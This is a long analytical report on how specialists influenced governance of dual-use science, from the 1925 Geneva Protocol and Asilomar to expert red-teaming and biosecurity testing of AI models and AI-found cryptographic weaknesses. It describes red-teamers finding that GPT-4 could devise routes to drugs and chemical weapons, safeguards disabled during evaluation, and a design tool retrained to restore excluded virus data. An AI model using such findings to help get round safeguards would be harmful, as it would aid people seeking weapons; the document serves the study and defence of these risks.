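Fifteen years earlier, American chemists had campaigned against an international ban on chemical warfare. The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, though it allows countries to make and store them. The council of the American Chemical Society adopted a resolution against the protocol on 3 August 1925.

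The society then lobbied every US senator, arguing that gas was more humane than high explosives. It could point to British figures showing that about 3% of gas casualties had died. It also said that countries would use any effective weapon they had, so America should be ready. Many chemists sincerely held these views, but the views also suited the society's interests, since at least 500 members had served in the Chemical Warfare Service, the army's gas branch, which was struggling to survive in peacetime. The Secretary of State met the society's representatives in November 1926 but could not get a compromise. A month later the government withdrew the treaty from the Senate without a vote.

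The chemists had no formal power over the decision. Senators turned to them for expert advice because the White House had not secured the support of the army and navy. Veterans' groups and the Chemical Warfare Service were lobbying too. In 1922 the Senate had approved an earlier treaty with a similar ban by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after its signing, but the Protocol waited about 18 months for a debate, which gave its opponents time to organise. The society contributed to the defeat, but a better-run campaign for ratification might well have overcome its opposition.

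The society reversed its position in September 1970, shortly after President Richard Nixon asked the Senate to reconsider the Protocol. The society's president, Alan Nixon (1973), later described the change in a letter to the Senate. By then the society had gone further than the government by endorsing a resolution to approve the Protocol without qualification. The White House maintained that the treaty left countries free to use tear gas and herbicides in war. About 70% of the society's members worked in industry, so close ties to business did not prevent the change. The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975.

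Polling in the early 1920s found that most Americans favoured a ban on gas, but the Senate gave more weight to the chemists' expertise. By April 2025, the treaty the chemists had opposed had 146 member states. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, credits it with laying the foundations for later treaties that ban the weapons altogether.

### How the chemical industry came to support inspections

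For chemists, the most important of those later treaties is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries negotiated for two decades and opened for signature in 1993. It needed chemical companies' help because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ballpoint pen ink and can also be turned into mustard gas. Inspectors would therefore have to enter commercial factories, whose owners feared losing trade secrets.

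American companies had opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began supporting a global ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives three reasons. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no sales to lose. It wanted to help shape the treaty rather than have one imposed on it. And public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had shown companies how much military work could hurt their reputations. None of these reasons depends on chemists having become more ethical. That makes the case a more useful precedent, because it is easier to give people a self-interested reason to support a ban than to make them more ethical.

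Independent experts had started earlier. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how, between 1970 and 1972, a working party of experts from East and West studied whether tracking phosphorus could verify that nobody was making nerve agents. From 1974 Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, held workshops on the treaty and took participants round chemical plants. At the workshops, negotiators could discuss problems that were not yet ready for formal talks.

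Trial inspections then tested the draft rules in real factories. In February 1989, American officials spent three days at a West Virginia plant that its owner, Akzo, had volunteered (Lewis, *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, 1989). Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had recently run their own trials. West Germany held one the same month at a plant that could switch between products, and submitted its findings to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), which was negotiating the treaty. Inspectors could use such trials to find out which records they needed to see, and companies could work out what they needed to hide. The final rules allow a plant to cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

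In September 1989, diplomats met company representatives in Canberra, where makers of 95% of the world's chemicals pledged to help achieve a ban on chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly with negotiators in Geneva. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, judged these meetings highly useful but noted that the companies tied their support to protection for business secrets.

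In June 1991, the industry associations made their most surprising contribution by asking for more plants to face inspection. The draft focused on factories making listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those factories were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of any plant that could make weapons or their ingredients. That would have made it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory and spread the burden of inspection to Western companies' competitors. Negotiators widened the inspections, but by less than the companies wanted. The US government had become worried about exposing sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to shield their young chemical industries.

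The chemical industry's own history somewhat overstates its support for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Council of Chemical Associations' *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* claims "full and unconditional support" throughout, but the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1993 that the endorsement was conditional on careful inspection procedures. The Chemical Manufacturers Association still testified in favour of the treaty before the US Senate voted in 1997. A White House fact sheet that the Federation of American Scientists posted as *Industry, business support CWC* (1997) says the association had run seven full trial inspections. The fact sheet, which was part of a campaign for ratification, also mentions a commercial motive, since staying out of the treaty would put at least $500 million a year of American chemical trade at risk.

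The Convention now has 193 member states, and inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile those states declared. Governments deserve most of the credit, but they could hardly have inspected commercial plants if the people who ran them had all opposed it. Small firms had less influence on the rules. The Office of Technology Assessment expected reporting to burden them more, and warned that officials would struggle even to find all the firms with duties under the treaty.

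### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s American researchers learned to cut DNA from one species and insert it into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some biologists worried that altered bacteria, such as ones carrying genes from a tumour virus, might escape and infect people. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments until the field could meet. They had no power to enforce the pause, and nobody had yet come to harm. But *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) points out that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do such work. As far as anyone knows, they all complied.

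The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

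In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this agreement. The guidelines set containment levels for experiments and banned a few kinds. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. Companies spending their own money did not have to follow them, though many did.

Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, finds that some people remember 1975 as a model of responsible self-governance, some as a needless interruption of good science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape outside regulation. There is some truth in each view. The pause was a real sacrifice in a competitive field. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen and the hazards came to look smaller. And the biologists settled the main questions before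 most outsiders had heard of them.

The organisers also chose the questions, leaving out deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes to concentrate on accidents. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in a few days. But the reason for omitting weapons turned out to be wrong. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025), people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely resolved the subject. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty in 1972 and was secretly expanding its weapons programme. Local residents had no part in the meeting, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some planned experiments at Harvard for several months while a panel of citizens examined them. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

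The anniversary summit, held at the same site in February 2025, tried to correct these omissions. More than 300 people attended, including social scientists, policymakers, artists and students, and the agenda covered biological weapons and AI. Some civil society groups still protested against the summit. Participants spent three months drafting proposals, which they called entreaties, and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10% of attendees endorsed, rather than one agreed statement. A threshold of about 30 people lets minority views into the record, but it also means an entreaty may not represent what most participants thought, let alone most biologists.

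The entreaty on AI proposes building safeguards into new tools and improving checks on DNA orders so that they can catch harmful sequences nobody has seen before. It also suggests data access levels, modelled on the containment levels that came out of the 1975 Asilomar conference, with stricter levels for riskier models. It says levels alone would not be enough and suggests other measures as well, such as checking users' credentials.

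The developers of Evo 2, a biological design tool that predicts and generates genome sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had added such data and posted the altered model online. Rice University concludes that safety by design "is bound to fail" without enforceable shared norms. One example is too little to support such a broad conclusion, and this one does not establish how well the altered model worked. It does show that leaving out data protects little once anyone can download and retrain the model. By contrast, an outsider in 1975 would have needed a laboratory to undo the biologists' precautions.

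### Security researchers correct an export rule

In the fifth case, governments acted first and consulted the specialists afterwards. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then license exports under their own laws. In December 2013 they added to the lists tools for "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, which had used it against dissidents and journalists.

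The new entry covered systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology created a problem for security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a working exploit to prove the flaw is real, then sends it with an explanation to the software's maker, who may be in another country. On a plain reading, the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and the researcher might need an export licence before warning the maker. A licence can take weeks, during which an attacker might find the same flaw.

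Many security researchers noticed the problem in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to implement the controls. The draft received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew because of the legal uncertainty from a hacking contest in Japan, where competitors demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. The department shelved its draft, and the US government went back to renegotiate the controls. It added technical experts to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had helped create Microsoft's programme of rewards for people who report flaws.

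In December 2017 the member states exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, but kept the controls on spyware systems. The researchers had no vote, but they persuaded the members by explaining, with examples, how the rule would harm the people it was supposed to protect. The correction still took four years, and the United States did not bring the controls into force until 2022. The revised rule did not end the spyware trade, partly because some important suppliers are outside the group.

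### What the outcomes depended on

| Case | Who acted | How early | Authority | What changed | Who had little or no say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | A few physicists | Before anyone could build a bomb | Persuasion and editors' consent | Failed in 1939; kept key American results secret in 1940 | Young physicists, the public |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925–26 | A chemical society and its allies | After gas had killed thousands | Lobbying | Helped delay US ratification to 1975 | The public, which favoured a ban |
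| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1978–92 | Trade associations and independent experts | After repeated use, while the text was still open | Access to negotiators, control of plants | Inspections that companies would accept | Small firms |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Leading molecular biologists | Before any known harm | Peer pressure, then grant conditions | Laboratory safety rules | Local residents, most other disciplines |
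| Intrusion software, 2013–17 | Governments, then security researchers | After spyware abuses | Export law | Exemptions for defensive work | Researchers, until the rule existed |

Voluntary restraint was possible because the field was small. If each of *n* groups independently holds back with probability *q*, the chance that all of them do is *qⁿ*. When *q* is 95%, that chance is 90% for two groups, 60% for ten, and less than 1% for a hundred. These figures are only a guide because real groups influence one another, and Szilard failed even though he had very few groups to persuade. A handful of companies make the most capable general-purpose models, so they could conceivably agree to a pause as the biologists did, but the hundreds of groups that build molecule generators almost certainly could not.

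A shared funder can turn an agreement into a rule without new legislation, as the NIH did in 1976. No funder has done this for the 2025 appeals or for voluntary pledges such as the one protein designers launched in 2024. This approach could reach only some AI tools. Public agencies pay for many university tools and could require safety checks as a condition of their grants. Private investors and customers pay for the largest models, so grant conditions would not cover them, much as the NIH guidelines did not cover companies in the 1970s.

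Restraint also needs a control point that most routes to harm pass through. Breit could work through the journals because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Journals offer much less control now that authors can post their work without an editor. Inspectors could check factories. The Wassenaar states tried to use national borders, where equipment is easier to control than emails between researchers. The owner of a hosted AI model can control its use at the server, but a downloaded model has no control point until the user needs materials or equipment.

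Even with a good control point, someone still has to judge what an exploit will be used for. The 2017 exemptions cover an exploit that a researcher sends to a manufacturer so it can fix the flaw, but not the same exploit sold for spying. A customs officer can at least ask who the recipient is, while a company whose model writes an exploit on request often has only the user's word for what they will do with it.

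State backing mattered in every lasting success, though its form varied. The biologists obtained it within about two years, and the chemical industry worked alongside governments from the start. The physicists managed without a law for a while, but the war helped persuade doubters, and most of the physicists soon went into secret war work anyway. Governments already influence the release of some AI models, as the United States did with GPT-5.6, but few pay comparable attention to small chemistry tools, which may deserve more. Heydenrych reports in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that the main message on chemistry at a 2024 OPCW conference in Morocco was that openly available retrosynthesis tools can help people with little training make chemicals that previously required experts. Heydenrych's account does not describe a test of that claim, but if it is even partly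 right, inspecting large factories will catch less than it used to.

The chemists' change of position between 1925 and 1978 suggests that specialists must also be able to exercise restraint without losing too much. American chemical companies supported a ban once they had stopped making the weapons. AI companies, by contrast, are being asked to restrict products they currently sell, and many chemists now rely on open tools that they would not want to lose. The physicists' scheme offered authors a dated record of their discovery in return for not publishing it. A journal or funder could similarly give the developers of a risky chemistry tool full credit for publishing their method while keeping the model's weights on a server.

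## What do specialists add to the testing of AI systems?

Developers have to test a model to find out what it could do for someone who means harm, and so whether its weights need to stay on a server. A programmer can check whether the code a model writes will run, but to check whether its laboratory advice would work, developers need someone who has done that kind of laboratory work, and sometimes people to try following the advice.

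### What a written answer leaves out

Specialists know which step usually stops people. Suppose a project has three steps, and a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The beginner's chance of finishing the project is about 4%. A model that makes success certain on both easy steps raises that chance to 5%. A model that helps only with the hard step, raising the chance of completing it to 50%, increases the chance of finishing the project to about 40%. A developer who tested only the easy steps would wrongly conclude that the first model was the more dangerous one.

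Specialists also recognise answers that agree with the textbook but would fail in practice. A vessel with 1,000 times the volume of another of the same shape has only 100 times the surface area to lose heat through, so a reaction that stays cool in a small flask can overheat in a large one. A chemist who has scaled up a reaction checks straight away whether an answer includes cooling arrangements, while someone marking it against a textbook might not notice that they are missing.

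Some requests are riskier than they appear. Thousands of honest students ask why cells keep dying in a dish, and the question contains no alarming words. But the answer could help a malicious user stuck at that stage more than any general account of a weapon.

Much of this knowledge is tacit. *The TEA Set* (1974), sociologist Harry Collins's study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, found no team that had built a working one from written descriptions alone. The successful teams had all been in contact with people who already had one. A novice with a perfect protocol is in a similar position, because they cannot learn from it what a healthy culture looks like or which of ten possible mistakes they have just made.

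The need for tacit knowledge is the main reason to doubt that a model's correct answers would let a beginner make a weapon. But some tacit knowledge could be written down and just hasn't been, and a model that can use a photograph to suggest why an experiment failed does part of a supervisor's job. So testers have to find out how much of the missing tacit knowledge a model can supply, and the answer may change with each new model.

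### Choosing what counts as dangerous

Testers must first decide which abilities to look for. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other universities advise them to look for general abilities, such as helping to create something that spreads from person to person, rather than work through a list of known pathogens. Lists are easy to follow and remain useful for controlling access to actual organisms. But biologists now combine parts of different organisms, and a list can give false reassurance about hazards it omits. Expert panels on laboratory research had reached the same view of lists years earlier, so AI developers could adopt it.

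Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first because a toxin or a non-contagious germ harms a limited number of people. That is a sensible use of scarce testing time, but it gives most chemical hazards lower priority.

The next decision is what score would be unacceptable. Pannu and colleagues want developers to set thresholds in advance, link each one to a particular response, and publish those responses before training and testing the model. A developer that has already built an expensive model has a motive to decide that the threshold was too strict.

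The form of the test depends on the tool. A developer can put written questions to a language model, but not to a biological design tool that produces only genome sequences. Evo 2's developers instead adapted an existing set of computer tasks that measure how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins. Testing whether a new biological design works requires making it, and making a dangerous one could cause the accident that the test is meant to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use a harmless task that draws on the same ability. Choosing that task takes specialist judgement, because it has to resemble the dangerous one closely enough to predict how well the tool would do on it. When Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2025, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

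### Writing the questions and measuring people

The best-known specialist test for language models is the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions on which Astra outscored human virologists. Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues introduced it in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025). Virologists wrote the questions, some of which include images, and other virologists reviewed them. SecureBio, which runs the test, says it covers fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. The test focuses on methods with dual-use potential and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

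Specialists provide the human baseline needed to interpret a model's score. Götting and colleagues gave virologists questions chosen to suit their own specialities and let them use the internet, but the virologists still averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and became the first OpenAI model to beat every virologist who had taken the test, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so.

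The marking explains much of why virologists would get fewer than a quarter of the questions right in their own field. Each question lists several statements, and a respondent scores only by selecting all the correct ones and no others. Suppose that each question has five statements and that respondents judge each one independently of the rest. The average virologist's score of about 22% would then correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly, because 0.74⁵ is about 0.22. Astra's score of about 56% would correspond to judging 89% correctly. On these rough assumptions, the model still has a clear lead, but a smaller one than the published scores suggest.

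Some human baselines also rest on few answers because, as SecureBio points out, experts often complete only part of a test. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about very rare knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. World Class Bio does avoid one weakness of the virology test, which lets respondents choose from listed answers, although a scientist with a failed experiment has no such list. In World Class Bio, respondents write their own answers, and markers compare them with a list of required points.

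Questions also lose their value if a developer trains a model on them. In its published assessment rules, SecureBio says it keeps some questions entirely to itself and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. Developers receive only summary results, so they cannot see which questions the model got wrong and train it to answer them.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

Chemists took part in one of the first large exercises of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that more than 50 outside experts tested the model between the end of its training in August 2022 and its release in March 2023. They included Andrew White, a co-author of the paper by Campbell and colleagues on altering chemical training data. Robinson, in *The AI conversation is just beginning*, a column for Europe's chemical societies, reported that chemists on the red team found that the system could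 devise routes to illicit drugs and chemical weapons. The testers also found that its answers were often vague or impractical, and contained errors that would have delayed anyone who relied on them. The testing needed chemists because a keyword search could have found the alarming answers but could not have judged which were likely to work.

The leading developers now test more systematically, combining automated question sets with expert ratings, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1, and assessments by outside groups. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is described in unusual detail. OpenAI gave the group access to two unfinished versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. The assessment included automated tests, and three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the models.

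One of the specialists' checks would have been very hard to automate. They described a set of samples and a research aim and asked the model to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a real study that was still unpublished, so it could hardly have learned them from the literature. It then correctly interpreted two figures from the study. In another conversation, the model misread a published paper and repeated the resulting false conclusion until the expert pointed out the error. A user who did not know the paper would probably have believed the model.

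Judging a model's safeguards is a different job from measuring its abilities. SecureBio asks for one version of a model without safeguards, to see what it can do, and another as close as possible to the one the public will get. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week, OpenAI had switched off the filter for biological content, and the testers did not systematically try to defeat the remaining safeguards. SecureBio therefore said it did not know whether those safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. A biologist can judge whether a cautious answer still gives too much away, but measuring how much effort it takes to break a safeguard also requires security researchers.

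As the last step, SecureBio writes its own report and sends it to the developer before publication. The developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details and says whether leaving them out materially affects its conclusions. For GPT-5.5, it concluded that helping people who are already experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". Most public discussion is about a somewhat different danger, a novice using a chatbot.

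### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the danger from novices directly in a preregistered randomised trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Both attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

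The models made no detectable difference to the main result. About 5.2% of the participants with a language model (roughly four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one (roughly five). The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If the models had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

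Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a language model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have hindered participants slightly or more than doubled their success rate. Participants with a model also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

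*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for work done on computers. Novices tackled difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts' scores on three of four tests. The models of 2025 could evidently give beginners good answers, but these helped them much less in the laboratory. This contrast is about the clearest evidence there is that a lack of tacit knowledge still limits what novices can do.

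The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old, and no published laboratory trial of comparable size has tested one as strong as Mythos 5.1. Trials like this take months to plan and run, so developers have nearly always replaced the models by the time the results appear. No one has run a similar trial in chemistry, where beginners face different obstacles.

### How well do experts forecast?

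If trials are slow, developers might ask specialists for predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AI and epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the institute asked them to suppose that a language model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell back to 0.4% with compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models.

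Most of the experts did not expect a model to reach that level before 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey and before the institute published the results. Knowing virology well did not help the experts predict how quickly language models would learn it, and the superforecasters did no better.

The forecast of risk could still be reasonable, but nobody can check it yet. The chance of getting through two years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 1.5%, and 99.4% if it is 0.3%. We could therefore learn almost nothing from two years without one about which estimate is closer.

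The experts may also have overestimated what success on the test would mean. The models in the laboratory trial came from the same generation as o3, which had already outscored most virologists on the test, yet novices who used them did not complete more of the work than novices without them. A respondent who expected a model to pass in the 2030s may have pictured a far more capable system than the one that did. A repeat of the survey would do better to tie the risk question to a measure closer to the harm, such as how many novices succeed at the laboratory work. Specialists are more useful for choosing that measure than for predicting when a model will reach it.

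### Testers who need an invitation

Most of this testing depends on the developer's cooperation. The developer chooses the outside testers, which version they see, and how long they have to test it. GPT-4's testers had months, but SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5.

Money is part of the problem. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and does other assessments for free. It discloses which arrangement applies, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and does not let developers control its work. These are good rules, many of which SecureBio wrote with other evaluators as a common standard. But a company can still decline to invite a critic back, so an evaluator that relies on early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it, even when it works for free.

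A short visit also limits what testers can find. If a model gives a seriously dangerous answer in one conversation out of 200, testers who hold 100 randomly chosen conversations have a 61% chance of never seeing it. Specialists improve those odds by going straight to the topics where they expect trouble, but this only helps them find the kinds of trouble they expect.

Outsiders often cannot check the results. Some companies keep their biosecurity tests secret because the questions could be hazardous. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers could share tests with one another and with governments. That would help companies compare methods, but most academic biologists would still be unable to check the results. Experts with access to the same model can also disagree about it, as Anthropic's three chemists did over Mythos 5.1, so with so few raters the result can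 depend on which experts are chosen.

### Cryptographers and the lattice results

In the autumn of 2026, outside specialists had two weeks to assess a possible danger to cryptographic systems that people worldwide were adopting. It came from a test in which Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to look for weaknesses in lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and certain problems about finding points in it seem to be extremely hard even for a quantum computer. Two American standards rely on such problems: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Both are forms of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

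Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and rumours had reached the press by 28 November. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), became public on 29 November. CIRG listed 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and offered advice on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. An Anthropic employee announced the group but said it was independent of the company. CIRG did not explain on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

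Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, the same day the group's verdict came out. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that a computer had checked the proofs. The cryptographers' main contribution was therefore to work out what a correct theorem meant for real systems.

The central result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a quantum attack on structured lattices, which are built from repeating blocks. For *k* blocks of size *n*, the attack takes roughly *n* raised to the power of log *n* steps, multiplied by a polynomial in *k*. With *k* fixed, this number grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, so larger blocks add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

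But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by increasing *k*, which raises the exponent. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions. Known attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical. The cryptographers themselves used AI models to improve the attack and to estimate how much computation it would need.

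They advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older systems much more easily. They also recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken part. They urged standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones. They said AI companies should report the systems they tried and failed to break, and how hard they tried, as well as the ones they broke. This advice is valuable for testing in general, because a failed attack is informative only if readers know how much effort went into it.

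Three days later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It told organisations to speed up their planned move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), NIST had already chosen a backup method based on different mathematics.

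Experts disagreed mainly about emphasis. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, though perhaps not ones that would threaten real systems. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, called the result "completely theoretical" and thought it had received too much attention. He maintains widely used cryptography software, so he has to decide what to change now, while a review group has reason to look further ahead. One CIRG member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, had a possible conflict of interest because he helped design the schemes behind both standards. But excluding people like him would have removed some of those best able to judge the attack.

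The outside cryptographers joined after the discovery but before publication. They could check its significance, advise users and influence how the public understood it. No public account suggests that they could have stopped the papers or helped to decide what the models would attack. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic consulted them. The consultation was still useful because they could publish their own conclusions and the whole field could read the papers. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) treats the episode as a case study in disclosure and stresses that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a working system. Someone with credibility had to explain that difference after days of rumour.

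### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems.

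Outside specialists had to guess at the details. Valsorda compared the National Security Agency's new advice with its earlier recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He also notes that NIST's expression of confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice work. He worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and take down important systems in the process.

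The companies had a serious reason for treating the two sets of findings differently. Publishing an attack that threatens nothing in use carries little risk, but publishing one that works against current systems could help attackers before defenders have replaced those systems. Both companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish migrating their own systems. Even while withholding an attack, they could let a few outside cryptographers examine the evidence in confidence and publish only their view of its severity, much as SecureBio publishes conclusions without the hazardous details. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

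The US government may be moving in the other direction. In a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). They said the agency was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

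A clearance rule would let the government choose which specialists take part. Several of CIRG's members work in Singapore, Switzerland, France and Germany, and the United States rarely grants clearances to foreign citizens. The agency that would see the findings first also breaks codes, so it can benefit when a weakness stays unrepaired. In December it urged users to abandon the weaker systems, but cryptographers outside government cannot check whether it would do the same after the next discovery.

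## Do codes of ethics and voluntary pledges change practice?

Specialists without a company's invitation or a government clearance can still set rules for their own conduct. Many have done so through codes of ethics for a whole profession or pledges about one kind of tool.

A code of ethics can influence people in four ways. It states a norm, so members know what their colleagues expect. Teachers can use it to train students. It gives members grounds to refuse an instruction or report a colleague, because citing a professional rule to a manager is easier than expressing personal reluctance. It can also deter people who do not care about the norm, if somebody has the power to punish breaches.

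Suppose a manager tells a chemist at a software company to remove the customer checks from a retrosynthesis tool because they slow down sales. A code of ethics helps the chemist only if she knows about it and it clearly covers software. Even then, she may lose her job for refusing unless someone supports her.

Some evidence suggests that publishing a code achieves little by itself. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University gave short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists, and found no observable effect on their decisions. Reading a code once is a weak form of teaching, so years of training might still work. But many societies do little more than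 post a code and hope that members read it.

Swiss biologists were sceptical too. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions with 46 scientists that the Swiss Academy of Sciences organised to draft a code. Most participants thought scientists had duties to society beyond the law, but a majority doubted a code would be useful, and many asked how anyone would enforce it. Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. Graduate students said their courses had not discussed misuse, even when they covered laboratory safety.

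The academy published an information brochure instead. Spiez Laboratory, which later prompted the drug-discovery experiment, adopted a dual-use code for its employees. An employer's code can have more force than a learned society's because an employer can make it part of the terms of employment.

### The chemists' codes

The best-known code for chemists began with a German proposal to the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 2014. OPCW's *March 2015 Ethical Codes Workshop Report* (2015) describes the first drafting meeting, in The Hague. Experts from 24 countries worked on the text that year and considered material that included 142 existing codes, according to OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report*. They concluded that the existing codes were not very visible to outsiders.

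The OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines* consist of nine short elements that other organisations can put into their own codes. One is that chemists should work to prevent the misuse of "chemicals, scientific knowledge, tools and technologies", which is broad enough to include an AI model. But the duty to report misuse covers only chemicals, scientific knowledge, equipment and facilities, and the duty of supervisors also leaves out knowledge. A chemist could reasonably argue that she must report the misuse of a model because it contains scientific knowledge, but it is harder to argue that a professor breaches the duty of oversight by letting a student publish a model that generates toxic molecules.

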